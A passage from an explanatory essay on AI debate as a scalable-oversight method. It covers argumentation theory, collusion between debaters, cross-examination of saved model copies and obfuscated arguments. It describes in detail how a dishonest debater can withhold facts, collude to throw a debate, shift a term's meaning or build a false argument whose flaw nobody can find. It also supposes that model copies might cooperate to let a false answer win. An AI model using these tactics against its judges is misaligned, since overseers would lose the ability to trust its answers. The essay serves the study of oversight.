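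NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't always prevent a dishonest debater from working out what to hide. Some debates are hard for every known method, but others are easy. In the Alaska debate, Alice has only seven possible sets of rules to consider, and she can see at once that mentioning January is risky. A debater in training also doesn't need to find the best set every time. It can earn more reward on average by learning a habit, such as never mentioning a fact it doesn't need for its own answer.

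The hardness also affects the honest debater, who has to find a winning set of arguments for a true claim. How hard this is depends on the win condition. Maher distinguishes seven aims that a proponent may have:

| Aim | What the proponent needs |
|---|---|
| Existential | At least one extension accepts the claim |
| Universal | Every extension accepts it |
| Unrejected | No extension rejects it |
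| Uncontested | At least one extension accepts it and none rejects it |
| Plurality | More extensions accept it than reject it |
| Majority | More extensions accept it than don't |
| Supermajority | At least twice as many extensions accept it as don't |

The opponent tries to prevent this. The grounded semantics has only one extension, so all the aims except "unrejected" are equivalent. Under "unrejected", Alice also wins when her claim is undecided.

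Under the grounded semantics, both players' problems are NP-complete. Under the stable semantics, one player can have a harder problem than the other, and which player that is depends on the aim, regardless of who is right. With the existential aim, Alice has to find some arguments and one extension that accepts her claim, while Bob has to find arguments that keep her claim out of every extension. His problem therefore has the form "there is ... such that for every ...", which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. With the universal aim, Alice has the harder problem.

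### When the debaters work together

These results assume that both players want to win. Maher also studies two kinds of corruption. In collusion, the players plan their moves together so that a particular player wins. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments.

This story illustrates Maher's example of collusion. Alice says that Alaska is the better choice, and Bob objects that the flights are too expensive. Alice replies that there is a discount. Bob can answer that the airline's website says the discount has ended, so he should win. To lose on purpose, he adds to his first objection that the airline's website is always out of date. When Alice mentions the discount, he can no longer use his answer, because he has already discredited the website. He runs out of useful moves and loses without breaking a rule.

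Maher has in mind software agents that argue legal disputes for people who can't be sure the agents will act in their interests. AI debate relies on zero-sum rewards to prevent collusion, because losing lowers a debater's reward. This works only if the debaters care about the reward. Two copies of a model that shared some other goal might prefer to let a false answer win.

An audit needs a standard of play and a way to check that the players have met it. Maher's earlier work required only that a player not give up while she still has an effective move, meaning one that produces the verdict she wants. Bob's trick meets this standard. Maher therefore adds a rule that every move must be minimal, meaning that a player may not include arguments she could leave out and still get the verdict she wants. Bob's remark about the website breaks this rule because his objection about the price was enough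 to get the verdict he wanted.

Maher proves that the rule never hurts a player who is trying to win. Alice can leave out an unnecessary argument and still play it later if she needs it. Playing it early might give Bob an opening or attack one of her own later arguments. But a rule that required each move to use as few arguments as possible could hurt her. In one of Maher's examples, a player can defeat two arguments either with a single reply that attacks both or with two separate replies. The opponent can answer the single reply but can't defeat both separate ones, so the player wins only by using two. That larger move is still minimal, because neither reply would be enough without the other.

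The proof that minimal moves are safe depends on the debater having another turn. If a debate has a fixed number of turns, Alice may need to answer an objection before Bob makes it, which the rule would forbid. The rule would also forbid her from mentioning January in the Alaska debate, because the glaciers are enough to win. A rule designed to expose collusion can therefore require debaters to withhold information in ways that mislead the judge.

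Under Maher's rule, colluding players have to plan an entire debate in which every move looks legitimate and the chosen player wins. He shows that this problem is in a harder complexity class than honest play for all seven aims, under both the grounded and the stable semantics. Without the rule, this wasn't true for some aims under the stable semantics. For espionage, finding a strategy that is certain to win is PSPACE-complete. Maher calls the game "resistant" to corruption for these reasons, though he assumes, as most experts believe, that the complexity classes involved are different. As with the choice of arguments, these are worst-case results, so corruption may still be easy in a short debate.

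No standard can expose every case of collusion. Suppose Bob has two possible objections to Alice's claim, and she can answer only one. An honest Bob doesn't know which, so he has to guess. If he is colluding with Alice, he can choose the objection she can answer. An auditor can't ban this choice without also banning an honest wrong guess. Maher concludes that collusion seems detectable only when the rules allow just one possible winner.

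The original rule against giving up early is also hard to enforce on language models. To check it, the auditor has to know which arguments Bob had left. This is possible if Bob's private arguments are a list of rules in a file, but nobody can list every argument that a language model could have made.

### Rules that make full disclosure pay

A designer could instead try to remove the reason for hiding arguments. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory for designing rules that lead self-interested players to behave as the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) applied it to Dung's frameworks. In the paper's mechanism, all players submit their arguments at the same time, and a program computes the grounded extension. Players can hide arguments but can't invent them, and each player wants the program to accept as many of their own arguments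 as possible.

Rahwan and Larson call the mechanism strategy-proof if revealing everything is a dominant strategy for every player. They prove that it is strategy-proof on the condition that none of a player's arguments attacks another of that player's arguments, either directly or through a chain of attacks in the graph with an odd number of steps. If Alice's arguments meet this condition, each can only defend the others or have no effect on them. Revealing one more therefore can't cause her to lose any of the rest, and the program may accept the new one too.

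The jury debate shows what can happen when the condition fails. Alice argues that the boy is innocent, that witness 2 contradicts witness 1, and that witness 2 has poor eyesight. In the version where the eyesight argument also undermines the contradiction, one of her arguments attacks another. Suppose Bob submits only the testimony of witness 1:

- If Alice reveals everything, the eyesight argument defeats the contradiction. Nothing then defeats the testimony, so the verdict is guilty. The program accepts one of her three arguments.
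- If she hides the eyesight argument, the contradiction defeats the testimony and the verdict is innocent. The program accepts both arguments she submitted.

Alice therefore does better by relying on a witness and hiding that the witness can't see well, even though the jury would want to know this.

In AI debate, a debater usually cares about one claim rather than how many of its arguments the judge accepts. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan and Larson, extends their analysis to players who care about a single "focal" argument and to players who can lie. The reasoning about chains suggests why lying makes honesty much harder to guarantee. If Alice can only hide arguments, she has no reason to do so unless one of them directly or indirectly attacks her claim. If she can also invent them, honesty is dominant only when no invented argument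 could help her. In an open-ended debate, she can nearly always invent an answer to Bob's latest objection. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, studies the same question for the preferred semantics.

Making everyone submit at once also has a drawback, because Bob can't reply to an argument he hasn't seen. He may not think of an objection until Alice gives him a reason to. AI debate depends on this kind of exchange to find the weak point in a long argument.

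### Judges who vote on the arguments

A designer might use a panel of judges to try to reduce individual mistakes, but the judges could then act strategically too. In *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016) studied groups in which each member labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Members can't choose these labels freely. For example, a member may accept an argument only if she rejects every argument that attacks it.

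They compared three rules for combining the labels. The sceptical rule keeps only the labels everyone agrees on, then marks as undecided any that the remaining labels don't justify. The credulous rule starts with labels that at least one member supports and nobody directly opposes, then makes the same check. The super credulous rule also fills in any labels that follow from the credulous rule's result. None of the three accepts an argument that a member has rejected, or rejects one that a member has accepted.

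Awad and colleagues assume that each member wants the group's labels to be as close as possible to their own. They tested several ways of measuring closeness and found that, under all but two, members could sometimes get a better result by lying. Under the sceptical rule, however, these lies are always "benevolent", meaning that they also improve the result for the other members.

Such a lie could work when two jurors both think a suspect is innocent, but one believes he was at a bar during the crime and the other believes he was at a cinema. Either alibi would defeat the claim that he was at the crime scene, which is the only objection to his innocence. Since the jurors disagree about both alibis, the sceptical rule marks both as undecided. Nothing then justifies rejecting the claim that he was at the scene, so that claim and his innocence become undecided too.

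The first juror can solve this by pretending to believe the cinema alibi. The group then labels the suspect innocent, as both jurors wanted. The result now matches the first juror's real opinion on two of the four arguments instead of none, and the second juror's on all four. But it also wrongly records that both jurors believe the cinema alibi. A benevolent lie helps the voters but doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. If judges are meant to provide independent checks, the designer loses information whenever one judge copies another to get a clearer result.

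### Searching a small debate for exploits

A designer can use a model checker to test a small debate exhaustively instead of proving a theorem about every possible debate. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and checks whether a given property holds. In a debate, a state could include the latest arguments, the attacks so far and whose turn it is. The designer writes an unwanted outcome as a logical formula, such as "Alice can force a win even though her claim would lose if both debaters revealed everything", and the checker determines whether the rules allow it.

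Jha and colleagues built such a translation to check whether a proponent has a winning strategy. They tested it on randomly generated graphs, limiting each test to 30 minutes on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives average times in seconds. In the graphs with fewer attacks, the probability of an attack between any two arguments was below one half.

| Semantics | Arguments | Fewer attacks | More attacks |
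|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 20 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Grounded | 40 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| Grounded | 60 | 618 | 1,532 |
| Grounded | 80 | 1,683 | Over the time limit |
| Preferred | 6 | 0.17 | 123 |
| Preferred | 8 | 0.35 | 275 |
| Preferred | 10 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

For the grounded semantics, the checker spent most of its time listing the states that the debate could reach. For the preferred semantics, the main difficulty was the formula, which requires the checker to compare the outcomes of different strategies. Specialised argumentation programs took less than a hundredth of a second on the same kinds of graphs, but they compute only whether a semantics accepts an argument, so they can't replace a model checker for testing other features of a protocol.

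Jha and colleagues let both players choose from all the arguments in the graph. To search for gains from withholding, a designer would also have to track what each player has revealed. With 40 private arguments, there are about a trillion combinations, before counting the order in which players reveal them. Model checking is therefore practical only for small debates. It could still be useful there, since the Alaska exploit needs only five private rules. Finding no exploits in a small debate wouldn't rule them out in a larger one, where debaters have more arguments to withhold.

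### Which assumptions hold for AI debaters

Withholding a fact helps a debater only if the opponent doesn't know it. Governatori and colleagues note that if both players know all the facts and rules, each can compute the verdict and the game takes a single move. AI debaters are often copies of the same model, so if Alice knows that the school's teachers can travel only in January, Bob probably knows it too. This makes hiding facts less useful than in a courtroom. It can still work if Bob doesn't think of the school calendar at the right moment, or if the debaters have access to different documents or tools.

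The assumption that each debater has a fixed stock of arguments fits language models less well. Rahwan and Larson justify it by saying that agents can't keep producing relevant new information forever. This is reasonable, but a language model generates arguments during the debate and may find more if given more time. A proof that Alice has no reply left may therefore hold only for the replies she has found so far.

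AI debaters can also make things up, which most of these models rule out. Withholding remains a problem, because a debater who can lie can still choose to tell only part of the truth. The results that favour full disclosure are less secure, because a rule that gives Alice no reason to hide a true argument may still reward her for adding a false one.

Finally, the models assume that the players agree on which arguments attack which. Debaters who use ordinary language can dispute this. When Bob says that January is too dark, Alice can answer that by a "good holiday" she only meant one with good scenery. The judge then has to work out what her original claim meant before deciding whether Bob's argument attacks it.

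## Shifting meanings, evasion and the cross-examination rule

If Alice can hear Bob's objection before deciding what she meant by a "good holiday", she can escape almost any objection. Participants in OpenAI's 2019 debates found this trick and several others. Barnes and colleagues described them in a 2020 write-up, which is still the fullest record of people trying to break the rules of a debate.

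### Debates about physics puzzles

The team wanted rules that would let a layperson get correct answers from experts. If a company pays a physicist based on how good their answers look to a layperson, the physicist has little reason to get the difficult parts right. An AI system that knows more physics than its judge would face the same incentive, so the team used human experts as stand-ins for such systems.

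The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and stayed honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The judge tried to pick the correct one.

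At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and see how accurately they judged compared with people who had read a single explanation or nothing. But these workers tended to rush, so the team switched to the more careful judges mentioned earlier, who could talk to the debaters but still weren't reliable.

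The early formats missed the team's target of more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes, and the researchers don't claim that the later rules met it. They set a high target because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. The high target also let them test new rules quickly, since they didn't need hundreds of debates to detect a small improvement.

Good questions were hard to find. The researchers tried a puzzle about slinkies, the toy springs, but videos showed only what happened, and nobody could explain why. Other puzzles had a second defensible answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest argument.

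### Dodging questions and choosing the framework

In one free-text debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied throughout the iceberg. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater, who was defending the wrong answer, asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. This gained him time and gave the judge another question to keep track of. Many debates never reached the flaw in the dishonest argument because both sides kept rewording their most convincing points.

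Bob can also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. He then makes claims that lead to the wrong answer within that breakdown, but Alice can't refute any one of them because they are all true. The researchers noticed that she did worse when she spent the debate attacking Bob's breakdown than when she presented her own case and he had to attack it.

Researchers tried several stricter formats, including formal styles of argument and rules that made debaters commit to claims in advance. The most useful change was recursion, where the next round deals only with one disputed part of the argument. This made it harder for a debater to change the subject. But recursion made another exploit more serious, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things.

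### One phrase with two meanings

The example that troubled the researchers most was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a full tub of water. The air escapes, and Bob argues that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and the escaping air weighs almost nothing, so the water level stays the same. But the ice sinks lower, so more of it is below the waterline. Bob argues that the iceberg's displacement increases, and that an increase in displacement makes the water spill over. Whether each claim is true depends on what he means by "the iceberg's displacement".

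| Meaning | The displacement increases | An increase makes the water spill |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ice below the waterline | True | False |
| The ice and the air below the waterline | False | True |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But if Alice challenges the first step, Bob says he meant only the ice, and if she challenges the second, he says he meant the ice and the air together. The debate moves to the step she challenged, the judge sees that Bob's claim is true in the sense he just gave it, and Bob wins. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

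Alice can try to explain that Bob used the phrase in one sense earlier and is now defending it in another. This didn't work reliably, because the explanation takes up much of her space and is hard to follow. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because Alice has only 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept and will be ambiguous too. The researchers listed more possible meanings for the phrase, such as the air that the iceberg displaces, and they expected the problem to be worse in harder subjects.

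### The rules that the team arrived at

The team designed its final rules to make each of these tricks harder. The rules narrow the debate round by round to one challenged objection. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither can set the framework first. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.

In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful on its own or with the objection added. The judge may read earlier rounds to find out what the words mean. Debaters can also number a piece of text and refer back to it, and the judge can trust that these references are exact.

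Barnes and colleagues weren't satisfied with what they told the judge to conclude from a conceded objection. If Bob has only a 10% chance of winning, he gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that. Alice should challenge it only if she is more likely to win the new dispute than to win with the objection conceded. She may therefore concede an objection that is probably wrong, or challenge one that is probably right.

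### Assuming that one debater is honest

The team also told the judge to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled him. If he finds strong evidence that one debater has lied, that debater loses. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge may treat it as true. These rules let him focus on finding a lie, which is often much easier than weighing two long arguments.

In training, the assumption that one debater is honest will often be false. Barnes and colleagues defend it by considering optimal play. Suppose that whenever one debater is honest, the judge sides with her more than half the time, whatever dishonest strategy her opponent uses. A dishonest debater then can't expect to beat an honest one, so optimal play is honest. This argument holds however the judge decides between two liars.

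How the judge rewards honesty can make a large difference to how debaters learn. If the judge rewards only complete honesty, an untrained debater that cuts its false statements from ten to two may win no more often, so training wouldn't reinforce the improvement. Barnes and colleagues raised this concern themselves but didn't resolve it.

One commenter suggested that the rule might reward gradual improvement after all. If a debate ends as soon as one debater exposes the other's lie, the one who lies more often will usually be caught first. For example, if half of Bob's statements and a tenth of Alice's are lies, Bob's first lie comes on average in his second statement and Alice's in her tenth. But this works only if the judge punishes even lies that have little to do with the answer. As the commenter noted, a debater about to be caught will argue that the point is irrelevant.

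### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

None of these rules stops Bob from changing what he meant by "displacement". For that, the team added cross-examination:

1. Bob makes an argument, and the system saves a copy of him as he is at that moment.
2. Alice picks something he wrote and asks the copy about it in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing what has happened in the debate since.
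4. Alice can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use.
5. She decides which of Bob's claims to challenge. Instead of making an argument of her own, she may show the judge the question and the answer.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts of it that Alice quotes. Alice and Bob have the same right to question each other.

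*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains that in American policy debate, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes after each opening speech. The speaker has heard everything so far and can adjust the answers to fit. In AI debate, Alice instead questions a saved copy of Bob, which can't choose whichever meaning is convenient because it doesn't know which step of his argument she is going to challenge.

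In the iceberg debate, Alice asks the copies whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air. If they usually say the ice alone, she challenges the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If they usually include the air, she challenges the claim that displacement increases. If Bob switches to the other meaning in the next round, she quotes a copy's answer to show the judge that he has contradicted himself. Bob must either commit to the details of his argument from the start, which lets Alice find the false step, or risk a visible inconsistency.

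The write-up also gives an example in which Bob claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to his claim that there are five up to 10, and then to his claim that there are two "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, Alice asks a copy whether "between" includes 5. The copy says that it doesn't, which leaves only 7, so Bob's claim is false. If the copy had included 5, the claim would have been true, but Bob would have counted 5 twice, once in each half. Alice would then have challenged the way he added the halves together.

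Bob's remaining option is to refuse a clear answer. His copy might say that the question is badly framed and neither meaning is quite right. Alice can reword the question to meet this complaint and, if the copy still won't answer, show the judge the exchange. Bob also can't easily rely on a claim later if his copy won't say whether it is true, because Alice can quote the refusal. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

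Language models make the copying easy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that a designer can run several copies of the same model, or query one model after removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said these saved copies were one reason debate had come to seem much more promising to her. She added that it wasn't enough for people to try to break the rules and fail. She wanted arguments that a rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies.

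*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate with transparency tools, which let each debater inspect the other's internal workings as well as its answers. Combined with cross-examination, these tools should let a debater inspect the opponent as it was at any earlier point. They might expose a copy that evades a question if they could show what the copy was trying to do.

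### Why questioning copies extends what debate can settle

Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, though the solutions themselves may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and most experts believe it is larger.

Without cross-examination, the length of the transcript limits what a debate can settle. A program can work out who wins under best play by trying every possible continuation in turn, reusing the same memory, so it needs only about as much memory as the transcript takes up. An ordinary debate with a transcript of polynomial length therefore can't settle anything outside PSPACE, however clever the debaters are.

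Suppose a map has 2¹⁰⁰ regions, a short rule determines which regions are neighbours, and Bob falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour the map without giving any two neighbours the same colour. Nobody could write down a colouring of that many regions. Whichever two neighbouring regions Alice asks about, Bob can make up two different colours on the spot.

With cross-examination, Alice asks one copy of Bob about the first region and another copy about the second. Neither copy knows what she asked the other. If the copies answer consistently, their answers describe one complete colouring. No valid colouring exists, so some pair of neighbours must have the same colour. Alice has unlimited computing power in this model, so she can find that pair. The judge has to read only two answers to see that the colours match.

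The write-up's argument uses a computation with 2ⁿ steps, where each state of the machine is too large to describe in the transcript. Bob claims a wrong final state. He and Alice narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the computation, as they did with the primes, but he can give only short, ambiguous descriptions of the start, middle and end of each stretch. After a couple of rounds, an exponential number of exact states may fit each description. Alice then can't work out which half contains the mistake with a manageable number of questions.

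The copies of Bob from the start of the debate solve this problem if they answer consistently about every part of every state. Alice can then treat their answers as a full record of the computation. She can work out what the record contains, so she uses it to narrow the computation to a single wrong step in n halvings, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If Bob changes one of those bits to make the step look right, Alice asks his earlier copies about it. If each copy gives the original answer more than half the time, the chance that none of ten copies gives it is less than one in a thousand.

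*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranks oversight methods, including debate with cross-examination, by the problems they could solve. Its proofs give lower bounds, so a method may be able to solve more, but they assume that the debaters play optimally. The NEXP result therefore applies to ideal debaters. Real debaters couldn't search a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions for the two that match.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination for easier problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. As in the earlier circuit example, the judge checks only the step that one debater disputes. For a computation of T steps with questions of length l to an outside source such as a person, the judge's time grows in proportion to l log T. The number of these questions the judge needs doesn't grow with T. Each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, little more than the computation itself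 requires, so the debaters don't need unlimited computing power.

### A liar has to be unpredictable and consistent

The NEXP argument depends on Alice knowing how Bob's copies will answer. She can clear up a single ambiguous phrase by asking about it, but in a huge computation she has to know where to ask. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption that Alice knows this by saying that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. One commenter objected that two copies working on different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters share the same internal computation until the final stage, but called the details uncertain.

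Bob wants his answers to be unpredictable so that Alice challenges the wrong step. But his copies have to agree with one another, and Alice could work out any method they use to coordinate. Barnes and colleagues believe this leaves the game without an equilibrium.

A game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two illustrates the problem. All four players are copies of each other, and teammates who choose different moves lose. If teammates choose at random, their moves differ two times out of three. If they both reason their way to rock, the other team can follow the same reasoning and play paper. The first team would then do better to switch to scissors, and the second would respond by switching to rock, so no pair of strategies is stable.

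This weakens the theoretical case for the rule. A proof that every equilibrium is honest would be true but useless if there were no equilibria. Debaters might also keep switching between ways of answering during training instead of learning to be honest. The honest debater has a strong reply to any fixed dishonest strategy, but the argument doesn't show that she has a single strategy that works against all of them.

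Bob may also use cross-examination to confuse matters or delay the debate until it ends in a draw. Even without ambiguous terms, he can try to force a draw by relying on an argument too long for either debater to check, because Alice then doesn't know which part to question.

### How honest copies can contradict each other

Bob can use the same rule against Alice. Suppose she is honest but each of her copies has an independent 5% chance of misreading a question or wording an answer badly. If Bob asks ten copies, he has a 40% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and he can show the judge only that one. Even if each copy makes a mistake 1% of the time, he succeeds in nearly 10% of debates. He can improve his chances by asking about something obscure. A judge who saw all ten answers could tell a rare mistake from a debater who keeps changing her meaning, but would have ten times as much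 to read.

Commenters on the write-up found a similar problem when discussing how people could use the rule. Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team proposed two substitutes. In the first, Alice objects when Bob's answer surprises her. The debaters go back to the round where Bob made the claim, he commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires both debaters to act in good faith, because one who expected to lose could keep going back forever.

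The second substitute, which the team hadn't tested, gives each debater a partner who waits outside the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his story, his partner reads the debate up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. Alice wins the debate if her partner guesses correctly. But a random guess is right half the time, so any debater who thinks their chance of winning is below 50% should demand the test, whether or not they suspect anything.

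One commenter proposed asking a yes-or-no question instead and giving Alice the win if Bob and his partner answer differently. This removes the guess, but it lets a dishonest debater ask something like whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. Two honest partners could easily disagree about that, while dishonest partners could avoid disagreeing by planning always to say yes. Another commenter suggested randomly reversing the question for one partner, so that two yeses would no longer count as the same answer. This would catch partners who always say yes, but it wouldn't protect honest ones from an obscure question.

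Cross-examination also can't always settle what the original question means. The commenters gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which depends on a definition nobody has given. In reply to another comment, the researchers said they define a debater's question by how a copy of the debater, saved when it wrote the question, would explain it. For the original question, they have to rely on the person who asked it, and they weren't sure whether its meaning could include things that person didn't yet know.

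### What a consistent debater can still convey

Even a debater that never gets caught in an inconsistency has some freedom in how it answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of cross-examination in which the answers are probabilities. In each round, one debater estimates the probability that the next step of a computation will produce a 1. The other debater either accepts the estimate or stops the debate to dispute it. After a dispute, the judge samples that step repeatedly and rules against the first debater if the estimate is too far off. The debaters also question copies of each other to get two random numbers, which they combine so that neither debater can control what the next step produces.

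The judge accepts any estimate within a certain margin, so a debater can push every estimate slightly up to hint at one thing, or slightly down to hint at another, and still win. For small pushes, the information conveyed grows with the square of the push, and it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Over a long debate, a debater could therefore tell the judge a lot about a subject outside the question. A narrower margin would limit these pushes, but making it ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

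Holland and colleagues suggest that the cross-examiner should also check for errors that persist over several rounds. An error too small to notice once can then be detected if the debater keeps repeating it. The check gives the judge more work, and it limits only this way of passing on information. The results are theoretical, and the verdicts in the model remain correct, but the results show that an opponent who tests answers one at a time can miss a pattern across them.

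### No published test with language models

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no success rate. In August 2020, the team published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. It offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters for at least two months and invited others to try to win dishonestly. Barnes planned to start with a few of these attackers and, if they found no problems in the rules, recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

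No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the cross-examination rule with language models, although copying a model is far easier than copying a person. Recent studies use simpler formats. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for assigned statements over three rounds and may not concede. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes its format from the protocols theorists have studied. Debates like these can't show whether saved copies would stop a debater from changing its story.

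*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, recommends cross-examination because competitive debating has long used it, but offers no experiments. Its author found the 2020 write-up only after posting, and proposed returning to that work with today's models. One person warned in reply that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken self-play, so each one needs a good reason.

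*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes all current debate protocols, including cross-examination, as insufficient in at least some way. It asks whether researchers can add counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without losing its protection against arguments whose flaws nobody can find. It also asks whether they could use techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a checker questions several provers who can't communicate with one another.

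## False arguments that neither debater can refute, and rules on how claims are broken down

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing what a claim means, but it doesn't help an opponent who understands every claim, knows that at least one is false, and can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano called this kind of argument an "obfuscated argument" in *Debate update* (2020) and reported that they had no solution to the problem.

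### A small error in every part of a count

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could trace Alice's mistake because he could count the primes in each half himself. Finding the mistake would be much harder if he knew the total was wrong but couldn't work out the correct count for either half.

Suppose a company's records list 1,048,576 payments, of which 1,024 never happened. Alice claims that the company made every payment on the list. Both debaters know that her claim is false, because the company has more cash than it would if it had made them all, but the cash balance doesn't show which payments never happened. The judge has time to check only one payment.

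Alice splits her total evenly, claiming 524,288 payments in each half of the list. The false entries are spread evenly through the list, so each half contains 512 of them, each quarter contains 256, and so on. For the first ten splits, her figures for both halves are wrong, so Bob can safely challenge either. After those splits, the remaining group has 1,024 entries, and only one is false. Each further split puts the false entry in only one half, and Bob has to guess which. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. In nearly every debate, the judge ends up checking a genuine payment and rules for Alice.

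If Bob tells the judge about the cash, Alice can reply that a loan or a late refund explains it. Ruling out every such explanation might take as long as checking the payments.

### Why the judge can't rely on a missing objection

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This rewards a dishonest debater for making her argument longer. Her opponent will probably find one false step among ten but probably not one among a million, and the judge will treat his failure to find it as evidence for her.

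If the judge instead rejects any argument that the opponent says is flawed, Bob can defeat every long true argument by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, to show how similar the two situations look. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if Bob could reliably tell which, he could use that ability to find the factors. Bob presents the test result and a proof that the test works. Alice answers that his proof contains a mistake that she can't locate.

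In both cases, the judge hears one debater defend an argument and the other insist that it has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is right, and so is almost every step he checks in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that a mistake in his proof would be easy to find. They were more worried about the physics puzzles from their experiments. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every puzzle they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. One argument for a true answer had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater.

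### Building a false argument without knowing where it fails

Alice can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a method for constructing such an argument in formal logic, so that Alice knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is.

Suppose she has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

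- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these two claims imply F, so exactly one of them must be false, but nobody knows which. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic a conditional with a false premise counts as true. If A is true, the second claim is false.

She can defend each of the two claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. For instance, to support A, she picks a statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A is true". After two rounds there are four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds there are more than a million claims.

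Alice picks a sub-claim that an honest debater could plausibly make. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports her answer. If she repeats this many times, she either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

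One commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a second debate about whether the argument is of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But she worried that a physicist may find an argument suspicious only because years of solving problems have taught them that its approach gets messy, and that they can't easily justify that feeling to a layperson.

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate and then quote from each other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Debaters with realistic computing power can then settle only problems in the complexity class MA, which falls well short of the PSPACE result. For a problem in MA, a prover writes down a complete proof and a fast checker, which may use random numbers, verifies it.

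### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, works within this limit. A debater has to write out every step in a form that a person could check, and the opponent points to a step that is wrong. In the payments debate, Alice would have to provide a receipt for each payment, and Bob would go through the receipts until he found a false one. He would no longer have to guess, though the search would take him a long time.

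An honest debater with limited computing power can therefore win, but only on a narrower class of problems. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' earlier example of a large code change, the system that wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

Many expert judgments would need an argument far longer than a million receipts, which a computer could write out. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. They may rely on concepts that took years to learn, and explaining an answer without those concepts makes the argument much longer.

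### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the approach of following one path through a large argument, but Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim down. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. A slightly simplified round works as follows:

1. Bob has already given a probability for the current claim. Alice says whether it is too high, too low or about right.
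2. Alice breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how the truth of one affects the others.
4. Software draws a set of answers at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim.
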